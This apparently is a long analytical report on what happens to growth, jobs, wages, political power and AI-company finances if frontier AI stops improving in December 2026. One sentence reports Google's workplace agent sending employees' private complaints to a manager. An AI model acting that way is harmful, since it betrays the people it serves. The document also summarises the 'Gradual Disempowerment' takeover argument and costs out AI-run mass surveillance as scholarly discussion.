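An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. Adding 1.8 points a year for ten years would require that speed-up on about 11% of all paid work. That share is believable, but the speed-up is less so, because the conversations do not show the time people spent checking and correcting the results afterwards. Anthropic lists controlled trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI slowed people down, though many of these tested older models.

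Anthropic's next study also counted failures. Its main finding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, was that Claude succeeded less often as tasks became more complex. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) gives the revised figures as 1.2 points a year based on data from the chat service and 1.0 based on data from the interface that businesses build into their own software, a cut of between a third and a little under a half. If adoption took all 14 years to 2040, the same total gain would add 0.7 to 0.9 points a year.

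These conversations date from November 2025. A stop in December 2026 would freeze models that fail less often and can take on longer jobs, so the allowance for failures should be smaller. Nobody knows whether the smaller allowance would offset the checking time left out.

### The model of Korinek, Jones and colleagues

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives a more complete calculation. It sets out three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030, without estimating how likely each one is. In the model, AI can affect the tasks of cognitive workers, but not those of other workers, such as electricians and carers. Cognitive workers do management, professional, sales and office jobs, and make up 62% of employment.

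| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Output above a path without AI** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
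| **Growth over the previous year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14% of work. Korinek and colleagues base that figure on how people use Claude, and they assume that AI takes part in 10% of the affected work. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but only for a few of their tasks.

The substantial scenario shows how the model works. AI takes part in 30% × 40%, or 12%, of the work that people did before. The gain on each task is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 57% in the table, and labour accounts for 60% of all costs. Hulten's formula then gives

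$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032$$

or about 3% more output from the same labour and capital. Most of the 8.3% increase in output comes from somewhere else. When AI does a task alone, capital replaces a worker, and that worker can move to another job. The economy needs more data centres and equipment, and by 2030 its capital stock is nearly 14% larger than it would have been without AI.

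The result is therefore sensitive to how easily investors can provide that capital. If they provide much less than Korinek and colleagues assume, output in the substantial scenario is 6.4% higher instead of 8.3%. If they provide unlimited amounts at today's rate of return, the gain is 10%. The split of income is also sensitive to the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

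The model assumes a smaller gain per task than Anthropic's earlier estimate. Anthropic's fivefold speed-up is a gain of 1.6 in logarithms, while Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and data from leading firms. Using a gain of 0.4 in Anthropic's calculation would cut its result from 1.8 points a year to about 0.45.

A halt in AI progress most resembles the modest scenario, the only one in which the gain per task stays the same from year to year. In the other two, the gain keeps rising, as it would if models improved. The match is imperfect because the modest scenario ends when people use AI for only a fifth of the work it can affect, and a world that kept the same models until 2040 would have another ten years to adopt them.

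### Extending the model to 2040

Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. Extending their equations is less risky if the models have stopped improving, although robots could still improve for other reasons. The table below shows the extended results for four kinds of stop, assuming adoption follows the same curves after 2030 as before. By the start of 2040, firms in the first two rows use AI for 72% of the work it can affect, and firms in the last two use it for nearly all such work.

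| When the models stop | Work AI can affect | Output in 2040 above a path without AI | Average yearly growth, 2026–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with few new uses found after 2030 | 20% | 6–7% | 2.4% |
| 2026, with new uses found throughout | 41% | 13–15% | 2.8–3.0% |
| 2030, after substantial progress | 30% | 24–31% | 3.6–3.9% |
| 2030, after extreme progress | 50% | 90–145% | 6.7–8.5% |

The lower figure in each range uses Korinek and colleagues' assumption about the supply of capital, and the higher figure assumes unlimited capital at today's rate of return. Growth without AI is 2% a year.

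If frontier AI stopped improving in December 2026, the second row seems more accurate than the first. The starting figure of 14% reflects what people had already used Claude for by late 2025, and the best models can now do much more. A higher gain per task is also plausible. Raising it from 35% to 57% in the second row would make output 16–19% higher than it would be without AI, with average growth slightly above 3%.

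The model could also understate growth because it includes only a small role for AI in research. In the model, AI helps research only by making the whole economy richer, and the research budget grows with the economy. Ideas also become harder to find as they accumulate, so extra research raises the level of technology without permanently speeding up its growth.

Other economists expect more. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports an estimate by Ben Jones and co-authors that wide adoption of current AI could double research output in some fields. If adoption doubled research output in every field in 2026, the stock of ideas would be about 15% higher by 2040 under Korinek and colleagues' equation for ideas, which would add about one percentage point a year to growth. The true effect should be much smaller, since laboratory work and clinical trials would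 still take time and many fields would gain less. But the effect would continue after offices had finished adopting AI.

EconoTimes also describes an argument by Alex Imas and co-authors that growth could be less gradual. In their account, AI that is good at separate tasks changes prices and wages slowly, but if AI agents become good enough at coordinating with one another, firms could suddenly grow much larger with few employees. Scaffolding might make this coordination possible without better models. Google's workplace agent sent private complaints to a manager, which suggests that current models are still some way from coordinating this well.

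### What the productivity statistics show

American productivity is already growing fast. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate, in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6%. Such a large revision within five weeks is a reason not to rely on a single quarter.

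Productivity growth looks more ordinary over longer periods. The average since 1947 is 2.1% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the full year at 2.1% before the revision, which raises it to about 2.4%. The Bureau first reported 2.2% for 2025. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculated growth of 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That is well above trend, but the period began before many firms made much use of AI.

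AI's direct contribution so far is probably too small to find in these numbers. Hulten's formula gives a total gain of 0.25–0.4% since 2024, using the mid-2026 starting values of Korinek and colleagues. Measurement error or the J-curve can easily hide a gain that small. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees early signs of a small gain from AI but calls the evidence debatable, according to EconoTimes. He is more confident that data-centre construction and rising share prices have supported demand. That support depends on continued investment, so it could disappear if frontier AI stopped improving, even while adoption was still raising productivity.

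### Does growth stay in its historical range?

Many people in the AI industry expect economic growth above 10% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think this is extremely unlikely within 10–15 years, even though they expect AI capabilities to keep rising steeply. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% in any year up to 2033.

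They recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in the same period. Few people who expect the higher rate have pictured a country ten times as rich by 2041, with ten times as much of what its people want to buy.

In their account, double-digit growth requires several things to be true together:

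- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated, instead of on scarce land, personal services and other things it has not.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and sets off very rapid technological progress.

If frontier AI stops improving, the first condition becomes much harder to meet and the last probably can't be met. Moll and Imas's 4–5% is therefore better read as a high figure for a world with frozen models than as a central one. *The economic impact of AI*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes a future closer to that world, in which language models do for verbal reasoning what spreadsheets did for bookkeeping. In that future, productivity growth might double to 1990s rates, but only after firms change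 how they work.

Official projections are lower still. In March 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office projected that the American economy would grow about 1.6% a year on average over the next three decades, held down mainly by slow growth in the workforce. Adding the 0.4 points from the first row of the table would bring growth back to 2%, and adding the second row's figure instead would bring it to about 2.5%. Some of this may be double counting, since official projections already assume normal technical progress.

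Growth of 2–3% a year is well within business as usual. The American economy averaged more than 3% growth a year in the second half of the twentieth century, though its workforce was growing faster then. But output statistics largely miss what households do for themselves, so a family that gets tutoring or free legal advice from a frozen model may be much better off without adding to measured growth.

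A stop in 2030 is a harder case. After extreme progress, the economy would be roughly twice as large by 2040 as it would have been without AI, and growth would clearly fail the test. After substantial progress, growth would average under 4%, but it would start at around 5% in the early 2030s, faster than in any year of the dot-com boom, then fall to about 3% by 2035 and close to 2% by 2040 as firms ran out of work to hand over to AI. A government that had based its pensions and borrowing on 5% growth would have to adjust to less than half that rate within ten years.

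## Jobs, wages and the political influence of workers

Growth of 2–3% a year would not guarantee that most adults could still earn a living from work, or that employers and governments would still need their work enough to listen to them.

### How a fixed technology changes jobs

The most visible effect of automation is that people lose work when machines take over their tasks. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one attendant, which raises output per worker but eliminates three jobs.

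Lower prices can bring some of those jobs back. Suppose AI multiplies the output of each worker in an occupation by $g$, and prices fall in proportion. If $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, employment changes by a factor of

$$g^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

If output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless, but doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. In farming, output per worker grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed.

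With frozen models, $g$ rises while firms adopt AI and then levels off. Employment in law or accounting might fall by 29% and then hold steady. If models kept improving, $g$ would keep rising, and an occupation with weak demand would go on shrinking.

Automation also changes the value of the tasks that remain. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Neil Thompson on how this depends on which parts of a job a machine takes. A tax adviser who no longer types in figures spends more of the day giving advice, which few people can do, so pay tends to rise. Pay tends to fall for a translator who only corrects a machine's drafts, because many more people may be able to do that work. Freelancers felt both kinds of effect early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release in November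 2022, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

New technology also creates new tasks. About 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But according to estimates that Korinek and colleagues use, the creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then slowed to about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017.

Cheap AI that doesn't improve could displace workers without doing their jobs any better, because a firm has reason to replace a worker as soon as AI is slightly cheaper. If a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $95, the economy gains $5 but the worker loses $100 of income. Economists call inventions that displace workers for such small gains "so-so technologies". Korinek and colleagues modelled a case in which AI does 90% of its tasks alone, no new tasks appear and capital is scarce. Output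 in 2030 was 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of output. Compensating office and professional workers for their losses would have used 84% of the economic gain.

### Adapting to AI that stays the same

If time horizons are growing tenfold a year, a student starting a four-year degree has to choose a subject without knowing what AI will be able to do by graduation, when horizons would be 10,000 times as long. Experts can't offer much help. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions about which jobs are most exposed to AI and finds marked differences. A 2020 forecast based on patents gave engineering and applied science high exposure, whereas forecasts since 2021 have given low exposure to physical jobs and high exposure to research, artistic and business jobs. If models stopped improving,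 students and schools could rely on experience instead, since a task that AI still did badly after people had spent five years trying to automate it would probably stay with people.

Retraining would also become a safer investment. Suppose a course costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay and raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year, so that it takes six years to pay for itself. If better models have a 15% chance each year of taking over the new occupation, the occupation has only a 38% chance of lasting that long. Tawil reports that the benefits of a major American retraining programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

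Engineers would keep finding new uses for the models even if the models stopped improving. In the previous section's projection where this continues throughout, the share of work that AI can affect grows from 14% to 41% by 2040. But most of that growth would be in tasks whose results are easy to check, so workers would have some warning.

A firm may leave a junior post empty this year because it expects next year's model to do the work. If AI stopped improving, the firm would no longer have that reason. It is unclear how many vacancies this explains. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much office work AI could automate, but they did not change their hiring plans.

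Tawil divides opinion about AI and jobs into three camps, including the "alarmed" and the "patient". The alarmed, who include Dario Amodei and Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace much of white-collar labour within about a decade. They argue that models will soon do most tasks in most office jobs, that employers will adopt them quickly, and that too few new jobs will appear. The patient, who include Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Daron Acemoglu, expect change to take decades because models don't learn from experience, make unpredictable mistakes and fit badly into existing organisations. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may have to check all of its work.

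The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys, because people will spend the savings on other things and entrepreneurs will start new kinds of business. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think markets will make this happen on their own. Others, including Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think it could happen if society encourages uses of AI that help workers do more.

A stop would remove much of the alarmed camp's case, which assumes that models will keep improving. It would also strengthen the excited camp's reply about new jobs, since AI could not go on to take those over as well. The patient camp would be right about the models' weaknesses while the stop lasted, but fourteen years is long enough for many organisations to adapt. New firms built around AI could still undercut older ones that keep their staff, as the alarmed camp fears. In an experiment that Tawil describes,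 start-ups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022.

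Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by 4%, so there was no general loss of jobs.

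The gap is growing. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. The widely quoted 16% figure from an earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is not comparable because it adjusts for changes at each firm.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Beginners suffer first because a small cut in staff can require a large cut in hiring. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. An employer who wants to shrink the staff by 1% a year without dismissing anyone then has to limit annual hiring to 1.5% of the staff instead of 2.5%, a 40% drop.

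The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. In a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice. This pattern is consistent with current models' strength in written knowledge.

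None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and point out several weaknesses. In their main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the difference shrank to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from zero. Something else could have been hurting graduates, or AI could have been affecting graduate jobs in particular. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

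Frank and colleagues offer a different explanation. In monthly unemployment-insurance records up to October 2025, they found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once they accounted for this, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They also found, in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

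Interest rates probably explain much of the trouble in 2022 and 2023. They explain less well why a gap among young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed their result. Unemployment insurance misses many new graduates, who often can't claim it.

Most broader studies find little or no effect:

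- Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found the mix of American occupations broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab still saw no clear effect on employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.
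- EPI's *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that unemployment rose over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.
- In Denmark, nearly everyone in workplaces that encourage chatbots now uses them, but a second round of research found no measurable effect on earnings, as Frank and colleagues report.

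These findings conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager doesn't count as unemployed. National surveys also cover far fewer people than ADP's payroll records, so they can't reliably track narrow age groups within particular occupations, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined several sources and found that workers highly exposed to AI had become less likely to find or switch jobs, while the tasks within their jobs changed more than other workers' did.

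Some occupations are shrinking. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives were among the hardest hit. Countries such as the Philippines, where more than a million people do outsourced office work for foreign companies, could be hit harder than the United States.

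The evidence on pay is less settled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting employment, not base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead found that real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Their data cover 321 occupations but don't separate beginners from experienced staff.

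AI probably accounts for some, but not most, of young workers' difficulties. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of them to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills. The next few years should make the causes clearer. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw the American job market regaining momentum in September 2026. If young workers exposed to AI stay behind during a recovery, a weak economy can't be the reason. Forecasts of job losses still deserve caution. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a well-known estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

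### Unemployment and wages up to 2040

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the American economy give very different results for workers by 2030, especially for cognitive workers.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
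| Labour's share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, against a path without AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against a path without AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Electricians, carers and drivers gain in every scenario, because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer and AI can't do it. Other workers can face large wage cuts even when unemployment is low. If wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower. In the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one, but in practice people who lose a job and find another typically take a pay cut of 10–20%.

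A shortcut makes it possible to extend the labour share to 2040. Let $m$ be the share of work that AI can affect, $d$ the share of that work done with AI, $\psi$ the part of this that AI does alone, and $\rho$ the number of new human tasks per automated task. Then

$$\text{labour share} \approx 60\% \times \bigl(1 - m\,d\,\psi\,(1-\rho)\bigr)$$

This gives 59.4%, 56.0% and 43.8% for the three scenarios, close to the full model's results. If frontier AI stops improving in December 2026 but people keep finding new uses for it, $m$ is 41% and $d$ is 72% by 2040. If AI does half of its tasks alone and one new task appears for every two it automates, as in the modest scenario, the labour share in 2040 is about 56%.

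By 2040, about 7% of all work would have moved from people to machines, after allowing for new tasks. That is slightly more than in the substantial scenario, but the shift would take 13 years rather than three and a half. Unemployment should rise by less than the 0.8 percentage points in that scenario, because there would be more time for retirements and new jobs to absorb the change. Output would be 13–15% higher than without AI, so workers' total income would be about 5% higher even though they would receive a smaller share of output.

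The result depends heavily on how people use AI. Anthropic's data suggest that about half of the use of its chat service looks like automation, compared with three quarters of the use when businesses build Claude into their own software. If AI did three quarters of its tasks alone, and only one new task appeared for every four it automated, the labour share would fall to about 50%. That would be a much larger fall than in the four decades after 1980, but most adults would still earn their living from work.

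If AI stopped improving in 2030 after substantial progress, the labour share would also be about 50% by 2040. After extreme progress, it would fall to roughly a third. Most people might still have jobs, but wages would no longer be the main source of national income, and governments would need to raise much more of their revenue from capital.

### Who would be senior in 2040?

A lawyer, engineer or accountant hired at 22 in 2028 would have 12 years' experience in 2040. If employers don't hire that person, someone else will have to do the work that requires that experience in 2040.

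Firms have often trained beginners partly because beginners did useful routine work while they learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the tasks that justified hiring beginners. Suppose a junior earns $60,000 and does $55,000 worth of routine work, so that training costs the firm $5,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and training costs $55,000 a year. The firm may never recover that money, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Each firm would prefer to let others do the training, and the profession could run short of experienced people.

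Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers may notice this too late. AI output looks like the work of a skilled team, so managers conclude they need fewer people. The remaining staff then spend more of their time checking, and those who leave take unwritten knowledge with them. The firm may seem to work well until something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. Rohde offers a theory without new data and draws mainly on software development.

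This problem would be worse in one respect if models were frozen, because experienced people would still have to check their work. Models that kept improving might be able to do senior work themselves by the time there were too few senior workers.

The full shortage of experienced workers would come after 2040. If a profession halved its junior hiring from 2027, by 2040 it would have half as many people with up to 13 years' experience as before, but just as many with 20 years' experience. The most senior ranks would not shrink until the late 2040s, so the coming shortage might not be obvious in 2040.

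Students may already be reacting, as enrolment in American computer science programmes has fallen. Those who stayed away in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. If models stopped improving before then, employers might have too few programmers who could supervise AI. Frank and colleagues found that graduates who had taken more courses related to what language models can do found their first jobs sooner after ChatGPT's release. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also earned more. The job data end in 2024, before programming agents became good, so students choosing a subject now can't rely too heavily on these findings.

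Professions can correct a shortage if they anticipate it. Pay for senior staff would rise, giving firms a reason to train people and sign them to longer contracts. Governments can also fund training, as the American government does for junior doctors in hospitals. AI could shorten training by giving beginners realistic cases to practise on. All of this would be easier if AI stopped improving, because employers could be more confident that the skills would still be useful in ten years.

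### From work to political power

People who can refuse to work have some power over those who need them to. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues build a much broader argument on this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden leap in AI or any AI system seizing power. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation.
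2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and strikes, boycotts and eventually votes lose their force.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for example when companies that employ almost nobody use their profits to influence the law.
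5. People can no longer reverse the process, even if many of them can see what is happening.

Some historical evidence supports the starting point, since governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so institutions that already work well can survive a change in how the government is funded.

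The second step needs much better AI than the models of December 2026. In the projection above, people in 2040 would still do about 70% of the work without using AI, and they would help with half of the rest. Workers' total income would be higher than it would have been without AI, so governments would still depend on taxing it. Governments would also still need human soldiers, nurses and builders, unless robots improved a great deal while the models did not.

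Workers could lose some of their influence well before they lose their jobs. AI could weaken a strike even if it did the strikers' work badly and only for a month. If call-centre staff walked out, for example, their company could use a frozen model to answer the phones until the staff gave in. Workers in physical jobs would keep their power to strike and might gain more, since their labour would become scarcer. Influence would move from office workers to electricians, drivers and nurses, which would change party politics, but workers as a whole would still have some power.

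Mass surveillance wouldn't require better AI either. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. A regime that relies on so many people has to keep them loyal. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, having the model read 5,000 words of each person's messages every day would cost about $310 million a year for a population of that size. If only hardware improved, this would fall to about $3 million a year in 2040. The model would make many mistakes, but a regime that wanted to frighten people might not care. In countries where courts and elections are already weak, frozen AI could do some of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

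A common reply to their argument is that political power doesn't come only from work. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote, although few have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that many countries extended the vote when they needed mass armies and industrial labour. No country has tested whether voting rights would survive if almost nobody's labour were needed, and a world with frozen 2026 models wouldn't test it either.

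Cheap AI could also strengthen the position of ordinary people. A tenant could get legal advice for a few cents, and a small union could analyse a company's accounts as thoroughly as the company's own advisers. Open-weight models would make it hard for a government or company to withdraw this help. However, landlords and employers could buy far more inference, and advice is of little use to a worker whose employer no longer needs human labour.

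Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be much stronger if AI stopped improving in 2030 after extreme progress. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take a transfer of about 9% of national output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy could afford it, since the rest of the population would still be more than 20% better off than without AI. But no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology, and workers hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated. Cognitive workers would have to win the transfer through politics as they lost their bargaining power at work.

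## What happens to AI investment when the frontier stops

The first big effect of a stop may be financial, because investors could reprice AI companies within days of concluding that better models were not coming, while workers and firms would have years to adjust to frozen models. At the end of 2026, share prices and data-centre plans were based on the expectation that models would keep improving and that revenue would grow several times over.

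### What investors are paying for

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40–50% to justify this valuation. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so revenue would have to grow five- to sevenfold by 2030. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*,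 reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

OpenAI loses much more. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The two companies' revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

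Both companies buy computing capacity years before they know whether customers will want it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, about half of it before 2031. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based largely on the company's share-sale documents, puts its contracted future revenue at only $13.8 billion. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's business plan also depends on progress. Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the plan centers on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

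Larger companies are paying for most of the construction. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to invest $720–740 billion in all of 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They fund much of this with profits from older businesses, but they are borrowing more. The Bank of England estimates that the largest data-centre companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

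### How models become a commodity

If the frontier stopped advancing, developers would compete mainly on price once rivals had caught up. Anthropic has already felt some of this pressure. It estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although higher usage more than offset the loss.

Open-weight models would push prices down further. Matsuoka reports that in mid-2026 GLM-5.2 matched or beat leading closed models on tests of long programming tasks, at about one-sixth of the price. Copying an older frontier is also getting cheaper. Matsuoka expects a frontier training run to cost $18–38 billion by 2030, while training an existing open-weight model further to match the previous frontier would cost about $5 million. If the frontier stood still, the same method would soon match the best models available. A ban on training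 would prevent this copying, so the few companies with the best models could keep charging more for them.

Falling prices would also hurt companies that own chips. Matsuoka calculates what share of tokens a data centre must sell at premium prices to break even, and considers 10–20% realistic. If competition lowers premium prices along with ordinary ones, companies that buy chips in 2027 would need to sell only 8–11% at a premium, but those that buy in 2028 and 2029 would need 21–38% if the memory shortage persisted. If free models were as good as the best paid ones, though, few customers might pay a premium, and even the 2027 buyers could lose money.

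Usage could still grow fast enough to fill the data centres. Under announced plans, installed capacity would grow about 2.6-fold by 2029, or 1.38 times a year. If engineers reduce the data each token requires by a proportion $e$ each year, the number of tokens must grow each year by a factor of at least

$$g = \frac{1.38}{1-e}$$

to keep the new capacity busy. With Matsuoka's central assumption of $e = 0.3$, tokens must about double each year. With $e = 0.15$, growth of 1.6 times is enough. A stop would remove the growth that comes from better models, but it would also slow the efficiency gains that leave chips idle. Matsuoka gives a 25% chance to a "Commoditization Crash" by 2030, without assuming that frontier progress stops.

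### An income statement before and after a stop

A stop would also save developers a lot of money, because they could end their training runs. Anthropic's third-quarter spending gives a rough idea of how much. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure but doesn't say how much of this was for training, so the table uses an assumed share of 40%. The post-stop figures are based on the assumption that Anthropic cuts training compute by 90% and staff and other costs by a quarter, with the cost of serving each token unchanged.

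| $ billion per quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Stop, same prices and usage | Stop, prices halve, same usage | Stop, prices halve, usage doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Compute for customers | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Compute for training and research | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Staff, sales and other costs | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Charge for matching staff donations | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
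| **Operating profit** | **−0.6** | **6.4** | **−2.1** | **0.5** |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

If prices held, Anthropic would keep about 38% of its revenue as operating profit. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed training share, since a 20% share gives a profit of $4.6 billion and a 60% share gives $8.2 billion. It depends far more on prices, and with no increase in usage, a 38% price cut would eliminate the profit. Cheaper hardware would help. If serving costs fell 1.4-fold while prices halved and usage doubled, the profit in the last column would be $3.9 billion.

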